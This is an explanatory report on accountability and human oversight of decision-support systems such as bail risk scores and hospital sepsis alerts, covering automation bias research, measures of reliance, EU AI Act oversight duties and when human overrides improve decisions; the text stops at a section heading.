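# Accountability and oversight of decision-support systems, and how reliance should set the level

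## Decision-support systems and who answers for them

A decision-support system is software whose output informs a choice that a person makes. The output may be a score, a ranking, an alert or written advice, and it counts as a recommendation when it favours one choice over another. Hospitals, courts, police forces, banks, employers and welfare agencies all use these systems. Some use machine learning, in which software derives its rules from past data, and others apply a fixed formula that a person could calculate by hand. Accountability means that a party must explain its conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Oversight is any activity that monitors and corrects a system, from checking a single case to regulating a market.

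Under full automation, the output takes effect without human review, as when a bank's fraud filter blocks a card payment. With decision support, a person decides how to act on the output. COMPAS, a tool used in American criminal courts, turns a defendant's record and questionnaire answers into a score for the risk of reoffending or missing a hearing. Judges often use the score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, according to Barot (2024), *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a literature review for the French data protection authority. In hospitals, software that tracks a patient's readings shows an alert on a clinician's screen when it estimates a high risk. A CV-ranking tool sorts, say, 400 applications so that a recruiter can begin at the top.

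When a recruiter stops after 30 of 400 ranked applications, the recruiter has decided about 30 people and the ranking tool has in effect rejected the other 370. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, treats decision-support systems as partially automated. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that a person who accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it has in effect automated the decision, which some scholars call "quasi-automation". The paper's example is a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation but, according to observers, frequently followed the tool. Frequent agreement alone is weak evidence of quasi-automation, since officers and software may have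 agreed for good reasons.

### Who knows what, and who controls what

Four parties have a part in nearly every such decision. With the bail score as the example, their positions look roughly like this:

| Party | In the bail case | Usually knows | Usually controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | The company that sells the score | How the model works and how it performed in testing | The model, its updates, and what the documentation discloses |
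| Deployer | The court system | Local caseload, staffing and contract terms | Whether to buy, how to present the score, how much time each case gets |
| Reviewer | The judge | The individual case, including facts the software lacks | Whether this recommendation takes effect |
| Affected person | The defendant | Their own circumstances, and sometimes that the data about them are wrong | Very little, beyond an appeal where one exists |

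One person controls the decision and another understands the system. On a common philosophical view, a person can fairly answer for a decision only if they had control over it and understood it well enough to foresee its consequences. In *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems*, Bagave, Westberg and colleagues (2025) apply these two conditions to medicine and argue that opaque models undermine understanding, while limited time and training reduce control. The judge in the table can reject the score but cannot see why it is high, while the designer can explain much or all of the score but has no part in the defendant's case.

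People other than the reviewer can also carry out oversight. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe software that flags possible bleeding on brain scans. A radiologist checks each flag before acting on it. A senior radiologist audits past diagnoses, a clinical safety officer watches for drift (the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change), and a compliance officer can order retraining. Only the radiologist can stop an error before it affects the patient being scanned, while the others protect later patients. The most serious failure, according to Gaube and colleagues, is an arrangement that gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm and so creates an illusion of human control.

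### Accountability as a relation

In political speech "accountability" often means little more than good conduct. Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), proposed a narrower meaning so that researchers could check whether a given EU body was accountable at all, and scholars of algorithms have since adopted it widely. On this definition accountability is a relation with five parts:

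- an actor, which may be a person or an organisation
- a forum, such as a court, a parliament, a manager or a journalist
- an account, in which the actor is under an obligation to explain and justify its conduct
- a judgement, which the forum reaches after it has had the chance to put questions
- consequences that the actor may face

Scholars disagree about whether the last part, the possibility of consequences, is necessary, and some hold that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens answers that this possibility distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information, even if no penalty is ever imposed. Bovens prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because a forum may reward good conduct, and because an ombudsman with no power to punish can still secure redress. The forum also need not act alone. For example, an audit office can expose waste, and parliament can then put pressure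 on the minister.

This definition excludes transparency and prior consultation, both of which are often mistaken for accountability. A vendor that publishes accuracy figures on its website is being transparent, but no particular body has to examine the figures or act on them. Consultation before a system goes live does not count because accountability in Bovens's sense concerns past conduct. Even an actor that is obliged to answer may not do so. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), which uses Bovens's model to study public challenges to AI, points out that an actor under challenge may comply, bargain for a partial change, deflect or refuse.

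### A sepsis alert

Suppose a hospital buys an alert system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every fifteen minutes, the vendor's model computes a risk score from 0 to 100 for each patient, using the pulse, temperature, blood pressure and laboratory results in the electronic record. The hospital has set the alert threshold at 60. One night, a woman recovering from bowel surgery has a mild fever and a quick pulse. Her score is 54, so no alert appears. The doctor on duty, who has forty patients, writes "observe overnight" and signs, and by morning the woman is in intensive care.

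For the doctor, almost all of Bovens's parts are in place. The doctor is a named actor who signs for the decision, a hospital review board can ask questions and pass judgement, and a professional regulator can end the doctor's career. The account is incomplete, however, because the doctor can explain how the fever looked at two in the morning but not why the model produced a score of 54, or whether it tends to score patients too low after surgery.

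The vendor could explain much of that. But it owes explanations only to the hospital, if to anyone, and only as far as the purchase contract requires. The review board cannot summon the vendor's engineers. The vendor has no forum to answer to, so nobody judges the model's part in the case or attaches consequences to it. The hospital's position is awkward because it chose the threshold and the staffing level and also runs the review, which makes it both actor and forum.

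The patient has the strongest claim to an answer but the least information. Bagave and colleagues call patients the "principal", the party who hands power over their care to others, and separate that role from the forum that asks questions on their behalf. This patient could take her case to a court or an ombudsman, but she has seen neither the score nor the doctor's note and may not know that the hospital runs an alert.

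Bagave and colleagues trace gaps like these to the fact that no body oversees the whole chain. Hospital rules govern the clinicians, while the developers answer to their own organisations. They propose joint accountability, in which clinicians and developers answer together for the final decision. The proposal is conceptual and has not yet been tested empirically. Sharing an obligation can also weaken it, unless someone decides in advance which questions each party has to answer.

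### Trust, reliance and automation bias

The review board will want to know whether the doctor looked less closely because no alert had appeared. That question is about reliance, not trust. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, the extent to which the person's decision follows the recommendation. Beliefs shape attitudes and attitudes shape intentions, but intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. A doctor may distrust an alert but follow it because there is no time to do anything else, or may trust it but never open the screen.

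People over-rely on a system when they accept a wrong recommendation, and under-rely on it when they reject a right one. Lee and See use the related terms "misuse" and "disuse". Their example of misuse is the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who left a faulty navigation system unchallenged for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Their example of disuse is operators in some paper mills, who rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them. A single instance of over-reliance does not show bad judgement, because a reviewer who always follows a system that is right 95 times in 100 will over-rely five times and may still have no better policy. Lee and See therefore ask about calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the system can do.

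Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice without checking it or despite other evidence, and errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the system raised no alarm. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured both kinds of error in an experiment with 80 students at a simulated flight desk. Half had an automated aid that prompted them about events on their instruments. The experimenters told this group that the aid could fail but the instruments never did.

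On six of the 100 events, the aid gave no prompt. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. Yet they underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. This clearly shows why people's opinion of an aid should be kept separate from their reliance on it. The aid was still worth having, since students who used it handled more of the 100 events correctly (88.67 against 83.68). These results come from undergraduates using a simulator, so they are a poor guide to how often doctors make such errors.

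A doctor on the hospital ward who starts antibiotics because an alert fired, although the chart points to ordinary inflammation after surgery, makes an error of commission. If the night doctor overlooked the signs of infection because no alert fired, that was an error of omission. A colleague who dismisses a correct alert because the previous nine were false is under-relying on the system. Barot recounts a laboratory experiment that found the same pattern in forecasting. People who had watched an algorithm make mistakes went back to human forecasts, even when the humans' error rate was up to twice as high.

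### The problem of many hands

If the board wants to blame someone besides the doctor, it has to show that the person helped cause the harm and was at fault, according to the philosophical account of blame that Helen Nissenbaum applied to computing in 1996. Nissenbaum described four barriers to showing this, the best known of which is the "problem of many hands". When many people contribute to a mishap, its most visible causes are often far from where anyone made the relevant decision. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revisits her argument and applies it to machine learning.

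The original analysis found many hands at four levels, and the sepsis alert has them at all four. No single person at the vendor is responsible for every development decision. Separate teams wrote separate modules. The model depends on another company's electronic record system, and the record depends on a thermometer that may have read low. Machine learning adds the people who chose the training data, those who decided what counted as sepsis in it, those who picked one trained model out of many, and perhaps an outside firm whose ready-made model the vendor adapted.

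With decision support, a person makes the final decision, but the software may already have shaped that person's judgement. If a doctor orders antibiotics after an alert, nobody can know whether the doctor would have ordered them without it. Causation is therefore uncertain even at this step, where the record looks clearest.

Fault is no easier to establish. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer classifier with a promised accuracy of 94%. As long as it performs at that level, its developers can describe any particular misdiagnosis as expected. The sepsis vendor can describe the score of 54 the same way. The hospital can reply that it bought a product with good test results, and the doctor can say that following an approved tool was reasonable. Each of these defences may be sound, even though the patient ended up in intensive care. Describing errors as expected is a modern form of a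 second barrier on Nissenbaum's list, treating "bugs" as inevitable. The other two are blaming the computer and owning software while disclaiming liability for it. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) describes the result in healthcare, where developers call their product a mere tool, deployers point to the vendor's marketing, and the clinician carries the liability either way.

Researchers disagree about whether better arrangements can fix this. Cooper and colleagues think the barriers can be weakened, because they come from the way companies produce software and institutions adopt it. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue that some combinations of actors, systems and institutions make accountability impossible, whatever effort people make. They identified 20 such conditions from 15 papers and 27 expert interviews, and found 17 of them in OpenClaw, an open-source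 AI agent that carries out long tasks with little human involvement. In one incident, the person running an OpenClaw agent could not be identified. A sepsis alert is a much easier case, because the vendor, hospital and doctor can be identified. Nguyen and colleagues also accept that accountability can become possible once the arrangement changes. For most decision support, then, the obstacles seem to be contracts, record-keeping and legal powers, which institutions can change.

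Oversight measures tend to change information, correction and consequences one at a time. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) cites New York City's rules on bias audits, which established procedural compliance but left repair to other mechanisms, and Canada's federal register of AI systems, which lets the public see the systems but not contest them. Among current mechanisms, audit trails and independent audits mainly provide information, human override provides correction, market feedback and liability provide consequences, and regulatory review can provide all three.

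## How reliance is measured and how strong it is

A hospital that wants to know how much its doctors rely on the sepsis alert will probably start with the acceptance rate, because the software can calculate it automatically. In a hypothetical example, the system recommends for or against treating each of 1,000 patients for sepsis, and a later chart review establishes which recommendations were right.

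| | Doctor accepted | Doctor rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation right | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Recommendation wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

The doctors accepted 92.5% of the recommendations, close to the 90% that were right, but this overall rate doesn't show how often they accepted wrong ones. They accepted 70 of the 100 wrong recommendations, an over-reliance rate of 70%, and rejected 45 of the 900 right ones, an under-reliance rate of 5%. Another group of doctors could have the same acceptance rate by accepting all 900 right recommendations and 25 of the wrong ones, which would be an over-reliance rate of 25% and no under-reliance.

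The acceptance rate also moves with the software's accuracy. If an update made the system correct 99% of the time, and the doctors still accepted 95% of correct recommendations and 70% of incorrect ones, overall acceptance would rise to almost 95%. An administrator watching only that rate might wrongly conclude that the doctors had become less careful.

No acceptance rate is correct in itself, so researchers compare the rate with something else. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes three such comparisons. Acceptance may count as excessive if it exceeds the system's accuracy, as it does here by 2.5 points. It may also count as excessive if people accept wrong advice more often than right advice, which these doctors do not, or if they abandon their own correct judgements for wrong advice more readily than they abandon their mistakes for right advice.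 The hospital cannot make the last comparison because it has no record of the doctors' judgements before they saw the recommendation.

### Recording a first judgement

Many experiments therefore ask for a decision, show the advice, and then ask again. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios for such data in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the exact definitions:

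- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR).** Take the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the advice was right. RAIR is the share of them in which the person ends with the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR).** Take the cases in which the person was right at first and the advice was wrong. RSR is the share of them in which the person keeps the right answer.

A reviewer who used advice perfectly would score 100% on both. Suppose the hospital's doctors had noted their own view before seeing each recommendation, and the same 1,000 cases broke down like this:

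| Doctor's first view | Recommendation | Cases | Doctor followed it | Final decision right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Wrong | Right | 100 | 55 | 55 |
| Right | Wrong | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 50 | 50 | 0 |

RAIR is 55% (55 of 100) and RSR is 60% (30 of 50). The software changed a doctor's mind for the worse in only 20 of the 70 cases of over-reliance. In the other 50, the doctor had already made the same mistake, so the alert neither helped nor misled them.

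Both ratios are necessary because a change that improves one can worsen the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) tested explanations that showed people similar past examples. These produced a higher RAIR than explanations that pointed to features of the case, but a lower RSR than no explanation at all. The examples made people more willing to accept the AI's advice, whether or not it was right.

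For numerical advice, such as an estimated risk, researchers often use the "weight of advice", which is the distance a person moves from their first estimate divided by the distance between that estimate and the advice. A doctor who first puts the risk of sepsis at 20%, sees an estimate of 60% and settles on 40% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The measure captures small shifts that a yes-or-no count would miss. A high weight may be sensible if the advice is good.

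Asking people how much they rely on a system is a poor substitute for measuring how often they follow its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated reliance correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's advice, explaining about 18% of the variation. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and argue that trust scores cannot show whether people follow correct advice and reject wrong advice.

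### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

Even the two ratios judge a decision by how it turned out, and a sensible decision can turn out badly. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, start instead from what a perfectly rational person could achieve with the same information. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own:

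γ = Pr(final choice = AI's recommendation | AI's recommendation ≠ person's own)

The reliance level counts only cases where the person and the software disagree, because when they agree, nobody can tell whose judgement the person followed. The sepsis doctors disagreed with the software 150 times and deferred to it in 75 of those cases, so their reliance level is 50%.

The next step is to work out where the doctors lost ground. Give one point for each right decision:

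- **The baseline is 900.** This is the better of two blanket policies: always following the software scores 900, and always following the doctor's first view scores 850.
- **The benchmark is 950.** A perfect judge would pick whichever of the two was right each time, and would fail only in the 50 cases where both were wrong.
- **The benchmark at the doctors' own reliance level is 925.** This judge must follow the software in exactly 75 of the 150 disagreements but chooses those cases perfectly. The judge gains 75 of the 100 points available where the software was right, keeps all 50 where the doctor was right, and adds the 800 where both were.

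The doctors scored 885, 65 points below the benchmark. Guo and colleagues would call 25 of those points (950 minus 925) reliance loss, meaning points lost by following the software too often or too seldom. The other 40 (925 minus 885) are discrimination loss, meaning points lost by following it in the wrong cases. They divide each loss by the 50-point gap between baseline and benchmark, which gives 0.5 and 0.8.

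On this measure the doctors *under-rely* on the software, because they follow it in 50% of disagreements when the ideal is 67%. Their over-reliance rate in the first table, however, was 70%. Guo and colleagues point to this contradiction in published research, where studies using the usual definition attribute a team's poor performance to over-reliance even though the team does worse than the AI alone. The two results are compatible because the doctors' main difficulty is telling good recommendations from bad ones.

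The benchmark of 950 is generous because it assumes that the charts always contain enough information to show who is right. Guo and colleagues treat this kind of estimate as an upper bound. If the charts contained no useful information about the 150 disagreements, the best policy would be to follow the software every time, which would score 900. Counting each right decision as one point is also crude for sepsis, because a missed case can do far more harm than an unnecessary course of antibiotics.

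Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations had not improved the results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants followed the AI more than was ideal, but found that this barely hurt their performance. Nearly all the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so getting people to trust it less overall would have improved the results by almost nothing.

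### Experiments with wrong advice

Published rates for accepting wrong advice range from about 4% to more than 60%, partly because researchers use different denominators. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, of similar age, who had attended university. Participants saw an aircraft for a few seconds and decided whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

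On the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public did so in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public when they looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups. Both groups also failed to follow right advice in about 45% of all the easier trials with AI advice. The researchers call this "algorithm aversion", but concede that some people may have been confident in their first answer.

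The experiment cannot establish that the cadets' advantage comes from their training, though it may. The cadets were already much better at the task, identifying 77% of aircraft correctly during practice compared with 52% for the public, and they took part in 2025, three years after the public did. The adjusted estimates account for practice scores but not for every other difference between the two groups.

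Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI, the participant's estimate moved across the threshold to agree with the AI. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

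Those 38 cases are about 7% of all assessments, including the many in which the AI was right, so the figure understates how often participants gave way to wrong advice when they received it. It could also overstate the AI's influence, because estimating by eye is imprecise and some people might have crossed the threshold on a second attempt without AI. The aid still helped on average, reducing the typical error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when participants had no time limit.

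*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a much higher rate. Participants followed about six in ten wrong recommendations, close to the rate for the hypothetical sepsis doctors. They overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of trials without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Training does not reliably prevent over-reliance. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial held in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

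Physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with partly erroneous advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment the gap was 14 points. On the leading diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%. The three other cases were the same for both groups, so the gap probably came mostly from the altered ones. If the groups did equally well on the unaltered cases, the gap on the altered ones would be about 23 points. Some of the gap may not be automation bias. The second group had bad advice on three cases where the first had good advice, and without a third group working unaided, there is no way to separate the harm of being misled from the loss of useful help.

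### The same risk score, with a recommendation added

In these experiments the advice gives people new information, so they might change their minds simply because they learned something. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses a change in Kentucky's bail law to study the effect of a recommendation when the underlying prediction stays the same.

From March 2011 to June 2013, Kentucky scored defendants with the same checklist, mostly about their criminal history. A total of 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. A court officer described the case to a judge over the phone, and the judge set bail within minutes. From June 2011, a new law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, but the scoring did not change. Judges who disagreed only had to give a reason, and a phrase like "flight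 risk" was enough.

Albright analysed about 131,000 cases. Before the law, judges set no money bail in 32% of cases. The new rule recommended no money bail for defendants with low or moderate scores, who made up 90% of the total. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, who served as the comparison group. Relative to them, decisions to set no money bail rose by about 50% for defendants with low or moderate scores.

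Part of that rise came from a separate change in June 2011, when officers, who had been free to leave the risk level out of the phone call, were required to mention it. Albright estimates that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, Albright attributes a 30–40% increase in lenient decisions for defendants near the line between moderate and high risk to the recommendation itself. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people facing minor charges with no risk factors, whose low risk must have been obvious to any judge.

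Albright's explanation is that a recommendation exposes the judge to less blame for mistakes. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can say that the release followed the state's advice. The results fit this account, but they also fit simpler ones. Judges may have disliked having to give a reason, or may have thought they should respect what the legislature wanted. Under any of these explanations, people can follow a recommendation more closely without believing the software any more.

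Other evidence from the courts also suggests that judges respond to the consequences they could face themselves. According to *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, judges facing competitive partisan elections became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions soon returned to normal, and misconduct by defendants awaiting trial hardly changed.

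In a 2018 brief for the American Constitution Society, researchers found that reforms built on risk scores in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations. The incarceration finding need not contradict Albright, who measured the first bail decision rather than how many people ended up in jail. Because judges varied so much, a statewide average may describe very few of them.

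### Why the rates differ so much

One reason people accept wrong suggestions from an AI is the effort of checking them. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 online workers checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted errors in some. Half the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to supply the right one. The second group made fewer corrections and let more errors through.

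The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this experiment as evidence of automation bias. But the extra work did not lower overall accuracy, because it also discouraged people from "correcting" figures that were already right. Accuracy was 68% for people who had to supply the right figure and 66% for those who did not, and a fuller statistical model showed no difference between the two groups.

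How hard an error is to recognise made a far bigger difference. Beck and colleagues' participants caught 82% of mistakes such as swapped digits, and 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. When spotting the error required an understanding of the reporting rules, they caught 31%. A promised bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference, perhaps because people who do not understand a rule cannot apply it for any money. (The bonus was also only £0.75.)

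Rosbach and colleagues tested time pressure by putting a ten-second countdown on half the assessments. Wrong reversals were as common with the countdown as without it, but the final estimates in those cases were off by an average of about 28 percentage points with it and 19 without. This comparison of error sizes is fragile because each condition had only 19 wrong reversals. Participants also generally moved closer to the AI's figure under the countdown.

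Expertise seems to give people some protection against automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found weak or no evidence of the bias when specialists did tasks resembling their real work. The bias was more common among online workers doing tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a stranger would reoffend. In Rosbach's study, more experienced pathologists also gave the AI less weight. This helps when the AI is wrong, but it can lead experts to dismiss good advice. The physicians in Pakistan show that a medical degree does not guarantee protection against the bias.

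Attitudes to AI also matter. Beck and colleagues had surveyed 1,230 of their participants a week earlier, and those who viewed AI favourably missed more errors. Sceptics were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Familiarity with AI has a less regular effect. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a study of 9,000 adults on which the West Point comparison draws, found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those who knew a little were prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The much smaller West Point comparison found no clear effect of AI background after controlling for the other differences.

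Finally, people respond to how advice is presented. In some rounds of the aircraft experiment, researchers told participants that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", and in others that testing was still under way. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5% of trials against 4.6%), while the young public sample treated the two almost the same. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, splitting the advice into separate parts for different kinds of data made people less likely to override it when it was wrong. Kentucky's judges changed their decisions when a risk level they mostly already knew came with a suggested action.

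### What laboratory cases cannot show

Experimenters plant errors so that they have enough to study. The physicians in Pakistan who received altered advice met an error in half their cases, whereas a hospital system might go for days without a serious one. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its quality varies. Experiments with many errors may therefore make reviewers look more vigilant than they would be on an ordinary ward.

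Most of these studies also leave out errors of omission. Kahn and colleagues could not measure them because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers. The patient in the earlier sepsis example, whose score of 54 triggered no alert, would not appear in any count of accepted recommendations.

The participants are also often novices rather than professionals, as in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Even when professionals take part, they usually lack information they would have at work. The pathologists in Rosbach's study had no clinical history for the patients and could not look at other views of the tissue. Participants also can't be sued or voted out of office for a bad answer, and a session of about an hour cannot show how people respond after a thousand alerts. These differences do not all bias the results in the same direction,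 so there is no simple way to correct a laboratory rate for use in a hospital or court.

Data from real decisions involve the people who actually make them and real stakes, but often don't include the correct answer. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody finds out whether that person would have committed a crime on release. If a doctor gives antibiotics after an alert and the patient stays well, the drugs may have worked or the patient may never have had sepsis. A deployer can nearly always count how often its staff accept recommendations, but in cases like these it can't tell which of those recommendations were right.

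## Human override: when a reviewer improves the decision

A reviewer overrides a decision-support system by rejecting its recommendation, as when a doctor orders antibiotics that the software advised against. Many laws and policies rely on overrides to correct the system's mistakes, but an override can also replace a right recommendation with a wrong decision. In the hypothetical hospital with 1,000 sepsis recommendations, doctors rejected 30 wrong ones and 45 right ones, so their overrides created more errors than they removed.

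### The steps of an override

Suppose the software advises against treatment because someone has filed another patient's blood test in this patient's record. To correct the decision, a doctor has to notice that the result looks odd, understand that the software used it, judge that the patient needs treatment, and order the drugs in time.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person oversees a system effectively only if they have:

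- causal power, meaning that their action can change the outcome
- epistemic access, meaning that they know enough about the risk and how to reduce it
- self-control, meaning that they can choose an action and carry it through, which an exhausted or bored person may not manage
- fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risk

On this account, a doctor who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the result, even if they don't care about preventing harm. Effective oversight also requires the right intentions.

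Gaube and colleagues build on these conditions by asking more practical questions, such as whether the relevant information appears on the reviewer's screen and whether the reviewer has permission to act on it. The table applies both accounts to the misfiled blood test.

| Step | What the doctor does | What the doctor needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Sees that the result does not fit the patient | The result on screen, in time, and easy to spot | Data scattered across several systems, or long uneventful shifts |
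| Understand | Realises that the software used the result | Knowledge of the software's inputs and typical errors | No training on how the software fails |
| Judge | Decides that the patient needs treatment | An independent view of the case and a clear standard for departing from the advice | The score has already coloured the doctor's view |
| Act | Orders the antibiotics | Authority, time and a working way to reject the advice | Fear of blame, or a control that changes nothing |

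How much a reviewer has to do depends on what the deployer expects. In the framework of Gaube and colleagues, the easiest task is to take over when the system fails or reaches its limits. It is harder to spot a wrong output while the system seems to be working. The most ambitious goal is for the person and the system to decide better together than either would alone, which is usually what people hope for when they have a judge or doctor oversee a score.

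Gaube and colleagues call the doctor's work real-time oversight because it can correct a single output before that output does harm. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases and changes the software or the way people use it. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. A doctor who corrects forty misfiled blood tests without reporting them helps those patients but leaves the fault in place. If the doctor reports them, a clinical lead can suspend the software for the affected patients and notify the vendor. Adding people does not guarantee better oversight. When the researchers worked through a hiring example, they found that appointing two overseers created a risk that each would leave the job to the other.

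### What the EU AI Act asks of designers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires designers of high-risk systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Sterz and colleagues analyse the text that the European Parliament approved in March 2024. It requires designers to enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

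- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

Article 26 also requires deployers to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which will now start to apply in December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

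Sterz and colleagues find Article 14's list of requirements uneven. The requirement for a stop button is concrete, but a proper understanding of the system's limits could mean many things. The list covers the system's output but not its input, where the misfiled blood test would appear. Automation bias is the only psychological problem it includes, though fatigue and low motivation can also make a reviewer ineffective. Article 14 also requires effective oversight without defining it, so standards bodies and courts will have to do so.

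A designer might try to satisfy much of the list with a manual, a warning about automation bias and a button for rejecting recommendations. But the hospital could not learn from any of these whether its doctors correct more errors than they introduce.

### The break-even rule

When there are only two options, such as treating or not treating, whether reviewers improve decisions depends on three numbers. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers reject (the detection rate), and *f* the share of right recommendations that they reject (the false-override rate).

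Without review, the error rate is *e*. With review, the remaining errors are the wrong recommendations that reviewers accept plus the right ones that they reject:

error rate with review = e·(1 − d) + (1 − e)·f

This is lower than *e* only if

e·d > (1 − e)·f

The hospital's software is wrong 10% of the time, and the doctors reject 30% of its wrong recommendations and 5% of its right ones. Per 1,000 patients, their review corrects 30 errors (1,000 × 0.10 × 0.30) but introduces 45 (1,000 × 0.90 × 0.05), so total errors rise from 100 to 115.

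Dividing both sides by *e·f* shows how discerning a reviewer has to be:

d/f > (1 − e)/e

| Share of recommendations that are right | How many times likelier the reviewer must be to reject a wrong recommendation than a right one |
|---|---|
| 80% | more than 4 |
| 90% | more than 9 |
| 95% | more than 19 |
| 99% | more than 99 |

The hospital's doctors are six times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one. Their overrides would reduce errors if the software were wrong more than one time in seven, but it is wrong only one time in ten, so they add errors. An update that makes the software more accurate can therefore cause a reviewer who used to reduce errors to add them, even if the reviewer works as before. The reviewer's behaviour may also change, since people tend to check a reliable system less.

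Counting errors gives them all equal weight. Suppose that letting a wrong recommendation through does *M* units of harm and rejecting a right one does *F*. Per 1,000 patients, the doctors prevent 30 errors of the first kind and cause 45 of the second, so review reduces total harm if *M* is more than 1.5 times *F*. Review also takes the doctors' time. If *F* is 1 and *M* is 5, review prevents 150 − 45 = 105 units of harm per 1,000 patients, and it is worthwhile only if the time spent checking one patient is valued at less than about 0.1 units.

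Rejecting a correct recommendation can do more harm than accepting a wrong one, which weakens the case for review. A doctor who rejects a correct recommendation to treat may leave sepsis untreated, while a doctor who accepts a wrong one may only give unnecessary antibiotics. The hospital should therefore apply the rule separately to recommendations for and against treatment.

### Judges who overrode a bail algorithm

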